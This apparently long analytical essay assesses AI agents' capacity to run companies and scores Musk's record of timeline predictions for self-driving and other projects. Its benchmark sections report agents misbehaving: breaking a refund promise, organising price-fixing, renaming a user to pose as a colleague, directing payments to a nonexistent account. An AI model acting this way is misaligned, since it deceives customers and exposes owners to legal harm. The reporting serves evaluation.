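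Most software companies have little use for some of these projects, such as redesigning an engagement ring or drawing a floor plan. The test also leaves out work they need. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists customer service among the exclusions, along with jobs whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. So 15.8% could be too high or too low as an estimate for a software company. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job.

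Cost is another obstacle. The researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professional's work. The true figure is lower because some projects finished under budget, but someone would also have had to separate the 38 acceptable results from the 202 unacceptable ones.

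The projects also show that METR's measure doesn't apply to all computer work. In this test, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Current models could finish in minutes some coding jobs that would take a person hours, yet they failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. An AI game studio like xAI's would have to try out its games constantly.

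### A simulated software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu et al., 2024) is the experiment that most resembles Macrohard, and one of the oldest. It simulated a small software company with internal websites, files and code. Language models played the other employees, and the agent had to message them to get information. The benchmark has 175 tasks spread across the company's departments (*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows*, 2025). An agent that finishes part of a task earns partial credit at a series of checkpoints (*TheMCPCompany*, 2025).

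The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested completed 30% of the tasks by itself. Agents generally did better at programming than at finance and administration, although many people would find the latter easier. In one case, an agent couldn't find the right colleague on the chat system, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

Models have improved so much since then that 30% is no longer a useful estimate of what they can do. The gap between programming and office work may have lasted longer, because office work, such as a difficult conversation with a supplier, is harder to grade than code. Programs can grade code automatically, so AI companies can train their models on enormous amounts of it.

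Agents have become better at operating office software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes. Musk wants Digital Optimus to do this kind of work, and its competitors are getting better at it.

### Running a shop

When an agent runs a business, its mistakes have consequences long after it makes them. If it buys too much stock in March, it may be unable to pay a supplier in May. *AutoVend* (2026) surveys tests of how well agents handle these long-term consequences, all of which involve shops of some kind, including online stores, a supermarket and vending machines.

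*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The agents had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Each task was simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over a long run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried the test, yet some of its runs collapsed. In one, the model declared the business closed, and when the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime.

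Andon Labs, the start-up that created the test, later extended it to a simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned the $500 into about $8,000, a record at the time, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000.

Some of the agent's methods would have caused trouble in a real business. It promised a customer a refund and never paid it. In a version of the test with competing agents, it organised a price-fixing scheme, which is a crime in the United States. The score counts only money, so this conduct helped the agent's result. The human owners of an AI-run company could also reward such conduct if they looked only at its profits.

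In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, while people did the physical work. The agent was good at finding unusual products on request but lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a while it told people to send payments to an account that did not exist.

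Later that year, Anthropic repeated the trial with newer models and better tools, and weeks with losses became rare. Much of the improvement came from procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which helped less because it approved far more requests for lenient treatment of customers than it refused. The shop agent still made legal mistakes, such as offering to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

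Many of the shop's customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to trick the agent, which made the test harder, since ordinary customers do this less often. But they also walked past the shop every day, which made the test easier because the agent never had to make strangers aware of the shop. A new software company usually finds that very difficult.

### Inside companies that use AI

AI companies have handed more of their programming to AI than other companies have. In a share filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly give instructions and review the results.

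The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than its share of the work. If an engineer spends a morning finding out why customers' files keep disappearing, then asks an AI system for a ten-line fix, the AI has written all of the code but the engineer has done most of the work.

Anthropic's estimate on a broader measure is much lower, with Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision. That estimate may be too high because it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. But the share was below 1% in February, and a rise that large in six months probably reflects a real change.

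METR spent time inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's daily code per engineer had grown more than 45-fold since 2024, so progress had sped up far less than code production. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

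By October 2026, AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. AI handled the other 12% or so by itself. For Macrohard to work as Musk described it, that share would have to be close to 100% in every department.

Data from OpenAI and Google also suggest that agents are much less reliable on everyday work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time on work that employees actually gave them. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

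The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete no more than 80% of them, however short the tasks were. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead of the ones in the data. But OpenAI has acknowledged the basic pattern, reporting in November that its models did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

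A software company also has to turn its code into products that people use. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A gap of this size can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the effort behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by 30%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they would rise by only 56%, because somebody would still have to plan, test and review. The limit on downloads is different, because making more software doesn't give people more time to use it.

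### Fifty steps in a row

An agent that does each small task well can still fail at a long job. Suppose a job has 50 steps, each depending on the last, and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With 500 steps, the chance is about one in 24,000.

Checking can greatly improve these odds. Suppose a checker reviews every step, catches 90% of the errors and never rejects correct work, and the agent repeats each rejected step until the checker accepts it. Out of every 1,000 attempts, 980 are correct, and the checker catches 18 of the 20 errors. About 99.8% of accepted steps (980 of 982) are then correct, and the chance of completing 50 steps without an error rises to 90%.

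| Method | Success over 50 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 36% | 0.004% |
| A perfect check at the end, with up to three full attempts | 74% | 0.01% |
| A check after each step that catches half of the errors | 60% | 0.6% |
| A check after each step that catches 90% of the errors | 90% | 36% |

The best of these checkers lets the agent do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success. Checking each step also wastes less work than checking only at the end, when a single error means redoing all 50 steps.

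The calculation treats every error as fatal, which is too pessimistic for many jobs, because programmers and agents both make harmless mistakes and fix others later. But it is too optimistic in assuming that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This is often false for GPT-5, which failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

A checker that runs on the same model as the worker, as in Macrohard's original design, may miss some of the worker's errors because it is prone to the same ones. If it misses half of them, the chance of finishing 50 steps drops from 90% to about 60%.

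In its Remote Labor Index tests, the Center for AI Safety found that results improved when a second agent criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. But when the researchers used an AI judge for the final scores, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge had to open the model to discover the problem, and AI judges often couldn't operate the software well enough to do so.

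From those figures, the AI judge caught at most 88% of the bad projects, almost as good as the 90% checker in the example. Yet at least 65% of the projects it accepted were bad, because GPT-5.5's projects were nearly always unacceptable, whereas the agent in the example was right 98% of the time before anyone checked. A checker that is very valuable for an agent's code can therefore be almost useless for its designs.

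Mistakes also take longer to discover in some parts of a software company than in others. An automatic test can find a fault in new code within seconds, and the agent can try again immediately. A company that has chosen the wrong product may learn this only after months of poor sales, when it has already spent the money.

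## Musk's deadlines for self-driving cars and other projects

Only two of Musk's separate deadlines for AGI have passed, which is too few to judge him by, and Macrohard has had hardly any dates. His record on self-driving cars is much longer. He has been predicting when Teslas will drive themselves since September 2013, and almost all of those dates have passed, so one can count how often he was right and measure how late the results were.

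By December 2026 Tesla was running driverless taxis in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. In 2015 Musk had predicted a date for complete autonomy, and the first driverless taxi rides came about eight years after that date. Owners of ordinary Teslas still have to supervise the software.

| Date | Musk's words | Due | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | "go to sleep and wake up at your destination" | 2023 | Missed |
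| December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | December 2017 | Missed |
| October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Missed |
| February 2019 | "That is not a question mark" (full self-driving) | End of 2019 | Missed |
| April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Missed |
| July 2023 | "better than human by the end of this year" | End of 2023 | Missed |
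| January 2025 | "unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin" | June 2025 | Partly met |
| April 2025 | Sleeping in the car "in many cities in the US" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| April 2025 | "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" | Second half of 2026 | Open |
| July 2025 | Taxis for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Owners can "add or subtract their car" from Tesla's taxi fleet | End of 2026 | Open |
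| January 2026 | "We expect to start production in April" (Cybercab) | April 2026 | Met |
| January 2026 | "between a quarter and half of the United States" | End of 2026 | Open |
| December 2026 | "everywhere on Earth next year" | End of 2027 | Open |

Musk first described the drive from Los Angeles to New York as a goal he felt "pretty good" about. Six months later he said Tesla should be able to do it that November or December. In February 2018, after that date had passed, he thought it could probably happen in three months, or "six months at the outside". The car was supposed to do everything, including charging itself. At the end of 2025, a Tesla owner reported crossing from Los Angeles to South Carolina without touching the controls, but he was ready to take over, and the car did not plug itself in.

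In February 2019, Musk said he was certain that by the end of that year a Tesla would be able to find its owner in a parking lot and drive to the destination without anyone intervening.

The promise of a million robotaxis was less wild than it sounds, because Tesla wasn't planning to build a million taxis in a year. It expected to have sold roughly that many cars with the necessary cameras and computers, and a software update would then let their owners send them out to earn fares. The promise depended almost entirely on the software, which wasn't ready.

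### Counting the outcomes

Volunteers maintain a public list of Musk's predictions about autonomous Teslas. In autumn 2026 it had 37 entries. The editors had marked 28 as missed, four as partly met, two as met and three as still open, and a recount gives the same totals.

The result of such a count depends on its rules. Here, each entry is one event with one deadline, so a statement that forecasts two things counts twice. A prediction counts as met only if the event happened as Musk described it, and one that comes true before its deadline counts as met immediately.

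Applying these rules changes one of the editors' marks. In October 2024 Musk said that the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, would be in production in 2026. The editors marked this as partly met, citing limited production and partial automation. But Musk had promised only production, and Tesla started it in April 2026. That makes three hits out of 34, or 9%. Counting the three remaining partly met predictions as hits would raise the rate to 18%.

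| Subject | Settled predictions | Met | Partly met | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete autonomy, or driving better than a human | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Unsupervised driving and taxis in 2025 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Driving or summoning a car across the country | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Most miles, or highway trips, on Autopilot | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Robotaxis in 2020 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cybercab production | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
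| Wide release of self-driving in 2022 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other carmakers realising they should license FSD | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First self-driven delivery to a customer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Fourteen of the misses are much the same prediction, because interviewers and shareholders kept asking Musk when the cars would drive themselves and each answer was counted separately. If each subject counts only once, he fully met two out of nine, or 22%. Dividing the subjects differently could change that rate, but only an unusual division would bring it close to half.

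The list may also overrepresent misses, because people tend to record bold predictions and remember the ones that fail. Some of the misses were narrow. In September 2025 Musk said Tesla's taxis should have no safety drivers by the end of the year, and Tesla began removing them on 22 January 2026, three weeks late.

The list also leaves out failures. At Davos in January 2026, Musk expected regulators in Europe and China to approve FSD by February. In December, 刘 (2026) reported in *特斯拉股东大会划重点* that he now hoped for approval across the EU and in China that same month. The target date had moved ten months in a little over ten months, a slip rate of about 1. Musk had been partly right about Europe, since nine EU countries had approved the supervised version by the third quarter, according to Ehsan's *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (2026).

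Three of Musk's 34 predictions came fully true. All three concerned things that Tesla could organise, and he made two of them no more than about three months ahead. In June 2025 he said that a car would first drive itself from the factory to a customer's home on 28 June. A Model Y made the trip of about 15 miles on time, by Musk's account with nobody on board and no remote help, and Tesla then switched it back to the supervised software. Cybercab production started in April 2026, as he had forecast that January. He had also forecast this correctly in October 2024, so he can be right about a factory well in advance.

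Musk's predictions were no more reliable when he sounded more confident. Six of the settled predictions, made between June 2014 and April 2025, include the word "confident" or "certain", and he missed all six. They overlap too much to count as independent tests, but a listener who trusted them more because of those words would have forecast less accurately.

### Delay factors for self-driving

How late Musk's predictions were depends on when self-driving is considered to have arrived. The most generous date is January 2026, when Tesla's customers in Austin first rode with no employee in the car. That was Level 4 driving in part of one city, much less than the "complete autonomy" Musk predicted in 2015.

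| Prediction | Predicted wait (months) | Wait until January 2026 (months) | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014: by 2023 | 110 | 135 | 1.2 |
| October 2015: about three years | 36 | 123 | 3.4 |
| December 2015: about two years | 24 | 121 | 5.0 |
| May 2017: about two years | 24 | 104 | 4.3 |
| April 2019: a year and three months | 15 | 81 | 5.4 |
| January 2021: this year | 11 | 60 | 5.5 |
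| July 2023: this year | 5 | 30 | 6.0 |
| September 2025: by the end of the year | 4 | Under 5 | 1.2 |

Between 2015 and 2023, Tesla took three and a half to six times as long as Musk said it would. His October 2014 forecast, which looked nine years ahead, was far more accurate than the ones that replaced it. When he made it, Tesla had not yet sold a car that could steer itself along a highway.

The September 2025 forecast was also nearly right, but it is weak evidence that his judgement had improved. Anyone who predicts every year that something will happen that year will be right eventually. Tesla also already had taxis on the road with employees in them, so he was predicting the next step of a project well under way.

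The factors are still growing on a stricter standard, which counts autonomy as complete only when a Tesla can drive without supervision wherever a competent human could. By December 2026, the factor had reached 5.5 for the December 2015 prediction and had passed 6 for the million robotaxis. On 4 December, the Texas register of vehicles authorised to drive themselves listed 1,958 Teslas, about 0.2% of a million.

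Musk's dates also slipped at a fairly steady rate. In December 2015 he expected full autonomy in two years, and in July 2023 he expected it by the end of that year. His predicted date had slipped 72 months in 91 months, a slip rate (s) of 0.79, about the same as for his AGI dates since April 2024. The formula 1/(1 − s) then gives a delay factor of 4.8 and an arrival in July 2025, six months before the first rides without monitors. Using his statements from October 2015, May 2017 or January 2021 as the starting point gives arrivals between October 2024 and August 2025.

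All four estimates were five to fifteen months too early, while the forecast Musk made in July 2023 was about two years too early. So a reader who knew nothing about cars could have made a more accurate forecast than Musk did by using his old predictions and some arithmetic. The estimates look this accurate partly because January 2026 is treated as the arrival date.

### What Tesla had delivered by December 2026

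Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, the date Musk had tentatively given. Invited passengers paid $4.20 a ride, and a Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat with a button that could stop the car. The launch therefore fell short of Musk's promise of unsupervised driving.

Tesla gave its first rides without monitors in January 2026. It expanded the service to Dallas and Houston in April, to Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and to Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. It began carrying passengers in Cybercabs in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. A ninth service, in the San Francisco Bay Area, still has a driver in every car because of California's rules, as Kothari noted in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

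Tesla's registered robotaxi fleet in Texas grew from about 420 vehicles at the start of September to 1,958 three months later. *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (IT之家, 2026) notes that the Texas records don't show where a vehicle operates or whether it has begun to carry passengers. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October, when the state had authorised about 800 Teslas, only 34 covered the Houston zone. That zone is about 250 square miles, so there was about one car for every seven square miles.

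The cars also avoid difficult driving. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) described zones that mostly covered small parts of each city, and cars that kept to slower roads and largely stayed off highways. Tesla has enlarged its service since then, but its eight driverless zones in Texas and Florida cover about 1,600 square miles, less than 0.05% of the country.

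Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, more than five years before Tesla's first rides without monitors. By October 2026 it was operating in 15 major American cities and completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Tesla announced in early December that its taxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, while Waymo's total was more than 200 million. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla hadn't made clear whether its figure included supervised driving.

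Tesla leads on some local measures. By 17 November it had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas register, compared with Waymo's 1,321. For one week in October it drove more miles than Waymo in Austin, and Musk declared the contest over. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, replied that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week across the country. Waymo was also growing quickly. Within about a week, it added more than twice the combined area of Tesla's three Florida zones (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

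Because Waymo started early, Musk's 2015 prediction was also less wrong about the technology than about Tesla. If he had said that some company would be running driverless cars somewhere in two years, the delay factor would be only about 2.4.

### The promises for the end of 2026

Three of the listed predictions expire on 31 December 2026, and all three will almost certainly fail.

In January, Musk forecast fully autonomous vehicles in "somewhere between a quarter and half of the United States", subject to approval, and in dozens of major cities. He didn't say whether he meant a share of the land or of the people. Texas and Florida together have about 16% of the country's population and 9% of its area, so Tesla would fall short of a quarter by either measure even if its driverless taxis served every street in both states.

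In April 2025 Musk predicted that millions of Teslas would be "operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026. Tesla had perhaps a few thousand. According to 刘, 1.7 million customers pay for Full Self-Driving (FSD), but their cars are not fully autonomous because they are still at Level 2, which requires a driver to supervise.

Third, Musk "confidently" predicted that owners would be able to add their own cars to Tesla's taxi fleet in 2026. In October Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, told shareholders that this would happen in the second quarter of 2027. Lambert noted that an owner's car would then drive unsupervised only in the zones where Tesla's taxis already run. If Elluswamy's date holds, the delay will be modest. In July 2025 Musk allowed himself 17 months, and the wait until the end of June 2027 would be 23 months, a delay factor of about 1.4.

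### The 99% forecast

On 3 December 2026 Musk told Tesla's shareholders that he was 99% confident its unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". The prediction is unusually precise for him because it includes an event, a deadline and a probability. If he is right, the delay factor for his December 2015 prediction will be no more than 6.

According to trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026), Musk said he would be shocked if Tesla's self-driving software didn't work everywhere in 2027, but that its availability would depend on regulators. His forecast covers only what the software can do, and it includes no way to settle whether he was right. If a country bans driverless cars, nobody will be able to show that Tesla's would have failed there. A fair test would need independent judges and very hard driving conditions, such as rush hour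 in Mumbai or a Norwegian mountain road in January.

Musk was more cautious minutes later at the same meeting, when he answered an investor who wanted to own a Cybercab. Ehsan contrasts this answer with the forecast. Musk said that Tesla was being "a little bit slow" about selling Cybercabs because they have no controls, and that it would be dangerous to let everyone recover stuck vehicles remotely. He expected Tesla to keep most of them, whereas in 2019 he had described a fleet of customers' cars. He named Las Vegas and Arizona as the next places for the Cybercab after Miami.

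These answers can reasonably be read as consistent, because software can work in a place years before a company has the depots, cleaners and permits to run taxis there. Even with a correct forecast about the software, customers would therefore know little about when they could use it.

### Why the cars took so long

Driving is easy most of the time, which makes progress look faster than it is. If a version of the software needs a human's help once every 2,000 miles, an owner who drives 1,000 miles a month will often go weeks without touching the wheel and may conclude that the problem is solved. A thousand taxis running the same version, each covering 100 miles a day, would need help 50 times a day with nobody at the wheel. The software has to become hundreds or thousands of times more reliable before it can drive without a human, but a demonstration ride looks the same to a passenger at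 either level of reliability.

The remaining failures also get harder to find. A car comes to a red light every few minutes, but it may drive for years before a mattress falls off a truck in front of it or a police officer waves it through a red light. Engineers have to collect enough examples of each rare event to train the software, which is easier for Tesla because it has recordings from customers' cars. They then have to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

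In May 2017, Musk predicted that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. He explained then that working 99.9% of the time wasn't enough, since nobody should fall asleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. He understood how reliable the cars had to be but underestimated how long it would take to get there.

Proving that a car is safe also takes a long time. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet exactly that dangerous would have about a 5% chance of covering 250 million miles without a death, so a company would need roughly that many miles with no deaths to be fairly sure that its cars were safer than average. Tesla's 10 million miles are 4% of that. Minor crashes are much more common, so they give an earlier signal. In January 2026 the news site Electrek estimated that Tesla's taxis had one about every 55,000 miles,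 compared with one every 200,000 miles for human drivers when unreported crashes are included. That was a small sample from a young fleet, and nearly all of the cars had carried safety monitors.

Tesla's choice of sensors probably added to the delay. Its cars rely on eight cameras, while Waymo's also use lidar, which measures distances with pulses of laser light. The argument for cameras is that people drive by sight and that cameras are cheap enough to put in every Tesla. But the software then has to work out distances from images, even in fog or facing a low sun. In April 2022 Musk said that solving driving meant bringing "neural nets and cameras" up to human ability or beyond. That is a much larger research problem than he described in 2016, when he called autonomous driving "basically solved".

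Waymo started years before Tesla and had a narrower goal, so its lead does not prove that Tesla's mistake was relying on cameras. Waymo mapped a small area in detail and ran taxis only there, while Musk wanted software that could drive any Tesla anywhere. When Tesla finally removed its safety monitors, it did so in limited zones, as Waymo had.

Musk has often blamed regulators for delays in advance. In April 2020 he called their approval "the big unknown". Regulation explains much of the delay to FSD in Europe and China, and it could hold up driverless Teslas there for years. But it doesn't explain why Tesla had no driverless taxis in Texas before 2026, because state law has allowed such vehicles since 2017. In California, Waymo obtained the permits it needed. Tesla still uses drivers there because, according to Lambert, it doesn't want to give the state the data that a driverless service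 must report.

Musk has admitted to being too optimistic. In July 2023, after predicting that the self-driving software would be better than a human by December, he said, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." Announcing the Cybercab in October 2024, he said that he tended to be "a little optimistic with time frames". He seems to have allowed for this with the Cybercab, because he settled on 2026 for production and got it right. In 2023, however, he gave a date only five months away. When he doesn't lengthen his estimates to correct for his optimism, his listeners have to do it themselves.

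### Rockets, trucks and a data centre

Musk's other projects show whether self-driving was a special case. This selection covers well-known promises and is not a complete record. The delay factors use the end of the promised year as the deadline.

| Project | Promise | What happened | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy, a large rocket | April 2011: first flight in 2013 | Flew in February 2018 | 2.6 |
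| Starship, a much larger one | September 2019: orbit within six months | Came close to orbital speed in March 2024 | About 9 |
| Cargo ships to Mars | September 2017: landing in 2022 | None had landed by December 2026 | Above 1.7 |
| Tesla Semi, an electric truck | November 2017: production in 2019 | First deliveries in December 2022 | 2.4 |
| Tesla Roadster, a sports car | November 2017: available in 2020 | Not delivered | Above 2.9 |
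| Colossus, xAI's data centre | May 2024: running by autumn 2025 | Running in September 2024 | About 0.2 |

Falcon Heavy is essentially three of SpaceX's existing rocket boosters joined together. Musk admitted in 2017 that joining them was far harder than it sounded. Once the rocket flew, it did what he had said it would, and customers have used it since.

Musk's Mars dates are harder to judge. He called them aspirational when he presented them, so they were closer to goals than predictions. Earth and Mars also line up well for a trip only about every 26 months, so a one-month delay in preparing a rocket can postpone its arrival by two years.

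The Roadster's delivery date is still slipping. At the December 2026 shareholder meeting, Musk expected deliveries in 2028, according to 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026). That would give a delay factor of 3.3 to 3.6. The Roadster is a low-volume car with no unsolved research problem holding it up, so Tesla most likely kept giving priority to other things. Tesla's humanoid robot has slipped less. In July 2024 Musk hoped Tesla would reach high production of the robot for other companies in 2026, and in December 2026 he expected the first outside deliveries around the end of 2027.

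Colossus is the main exception to Musk's record of missed deadlines. xAI set up 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days, by Musk's account, and finished roughly a year before the date he had reportedly given investors. The company moved into an empty factory, bought chips that already existed, and brought in gas turbines when the local grid couldn't supply enough power. Each step was difficult and expensive, but people already knew how to do it. Money and long hours can greatly speed up that kind of work. They help less when nobody yet knows how to solve the problem, as with self-driving cars in 2016.

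Musk's best results, including the Cybercab and the self-driven delivery, came when his companies already had a working method and needed to carry it out. The pattern is imperfect, since the Roadster needed no scientific breakthrough and Starship mixed construction with research. Grok 5 has also taken more than three times as long as he first said, even though xAI had already trained several large models.

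### Whether "late but delivered" is accurate

Musk's supporters often say that he is late but delivers in the end. That is true of Falcon Heavy and the Semi, and partly true of Tesla's driverless taxis. Many critics correctly said in 2020 that Tesla wouldn't run a car without a driver that year, but those who said it never would were wrong.

As a general rule, though, the saying is almost impossible to refute, because anything that hasn't arrived can be called "late". Setting a limit, such as three times the predicted wait, would make it testable. Of the six projects in the table, Falcon Heavy, the Semi and Colossus met that limit. Starship missed it, and the Roadster will too unless deliveries begin by February 2027. The Mars landing has until 2033. None of the 2015–2023 driving predictions with a delay factor in the earlier table would meet the limit, even with January 2026 as the arrival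 date.

The saying also leaves out how what Tesla delivered differs from what Musk promised. He promised a million taxis owned by customers, but Tesla delivered a couple of thousand and owns nearly all of them. Instead of a car that could drive its owner anywhere, it delivered a ride across part of Houston. These are steps towards the original promises, and the rest may follow quickly now that the fleet is growing. But calling them the same product delivered late credits Musk with work that Tesla hasn't done yet.

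For someone who has paid in advance, a delay can matter as much as a failure. Tesla began selling "Full Self-Driving" in October 2016. According to Lambert, buyers expected to be able to sleep while the car drove them to their destination. A buyer who kept that car would still have to watch the road in December 2026, after owning it for ten years.

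## Statements in filings, pay plans, lawsuits and bets

Musk usually loses little by giving a wrong date, though a buyer who relies on it can lose thousands of dollars. His companies risk more when they write to investors or regulators. SpaceX, for example, can owe shareholders money for a false statement in a share prospectus, even if nobody meant to deceive them. Comparing such documents with Musk's public remarks therefore gives some evidence of what the people closest to the projects expect.

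The documents are also biased, usually towards pessimism. US securities law requires companies to list their risks in a prospectus. Wang (2026), reporting on an early version of SpaceX's prospectus, noted that the list also protects companies from later lawsuits. Lawyers gain little by leaving a risk out, so SpaceX warned investors about hurricanes and solar flares as well as late products. Readers can learn almost nothing from a general warning that something may fail, but they can learn more from specific facts, such as whether two companies have agreed on a timetable, and from the dates a company is willing to print.

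| Subject | Musk in public | In a document |
|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than any human | January 2026: perhaps that year, 2027 at the latest | June 2026: no date in SpaceX's summary of its plans |
| Grok 5 | August 2025: out by the end of the year | June 2026: in training, no release date |
| Macrohard | August 2025: "very real" | June 2026: in development, no launch date |
| Tesla's driving software | January 2021: more reliable than a human that year | March 2021: Level 2 |
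| A million robotaxis | April 2019: on the road in 2020 | November 2025: ten years allowed |

### The SpaceX prospectus

In the summary of its June 2026 prospectus, SpaceX gave no date for AGI, although Musk had given one at Davos less than five months earlier. The company gave dates for some other plans, such as a new generation of phone satellites that it expected to start launching in 2027. It said it was training Grok 5 but gave no release date.

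The AGI date may be missing because AGI has no agreed definition, so a careful lawyer would remove a date for it whatever the engineers believed. That explains the missing dates for Grok 5 and Macrohard less well, because they are SpaceX's own products. By June Musk had already missed two release dates for Grok 5, and the company didn't give investors a third.

In its summary, SpaceX also described Macrohard more modestly than Musk had in 2025, as a platform that would imitate digital workflows and help people operate computers, with "dramatic increases in human productivity". It mentioned a company with no human staff only in the glossary's definition. Elsewhere, SpaceX listed "human augmentation systems" among projects in the early stages of conception, design and development. That phrase probably covers Macrohard, because SpaceX described Macrohard as augmenting human operation of computers.

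The state of the agreement with Tesla is more informative than any of these descriptions. Electrek (2026) found that SpaceX and Tesla had only a general framework for both Macrohard and the Terafab chip project, with no money committed and no timelines. SpaceX had little reason to understate the agreement, because a signed contract would have helped it sell shares.

SpaceX gave a general warning that its strategy might take longer than it anticipated, and that timelines for some unproven projects "may be difficult or impossible to determine". Almost any company with ambitious plans could write that. SpaceX's bylaws also require certain shareholder claims to go to arbitration instead of court, which reduces what a mistake could cost the company.

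### The $28.5 trillion market

Other parts of the prospectus are more optimistic, because SpaceX was also trying to sell shares. It put its "total addressable market" at $28.5 trillion, which it called the largest in human history. Wang and Seetharaman define this as the revenue a company could earn if it won every customer in a market. If a town spends $10 million a year on bread, that is the addressable market of every bakery there, even one that sells only $50,000 worth.

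| Part of the estimate | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | 22,700 | 80% |
| AI infrastructure | 2,400 | 8% |
| Consumer AI subscriptions | 760 | 3% |
| Digital advertising | 600 | 2% |
| Satellite internet and phone service | 1,610 | 6% |
| Space | 370 | 1% |

The first four rows make up SpaceX's AI market, which is 93% of the total. In 2025 SpaceX's AI business, including X, had revenue of $3.2 billion, or about $1 for every $8,300 in that market.

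SpaceX based the AI figure partly on other organisations' projections of demand for data centres. It added its own assumptions about how much of that capacity AI would use, how busy the machines would be and what customers would pay. The result is very sensitive to those assumptions. Halving the assumed price alone would halve an estimate built this way.

Businesses probably wouldn't spend $22.7 trillion on AI applications, roughly three quarters of annual US economic output, unless AI took over much of the work people now do. So the estimate fits Musk's view of where AI is heading. But it is an upper limit on sales, with no deadline for reaching any part of it, so it doesn't support 2026 or 2027 as the year of AGI.

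### Where SpaceX put its money and its chips

In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX invested $7.7 billion in equipment and buildings for AI, about three quarters of what it invested in equipment and buildings across all its businesses. Spending is harder to fake than a market estimate, so Musk evidently expects AI to be extremely valuable. But the same investment would make sense if AGI were ten years away and ordinary AI products sold well in the meantime.

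In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic, one of the companies that Musk later ranked ahead of xAI. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or $15 billion a year. This is nearly five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's entire AI business.

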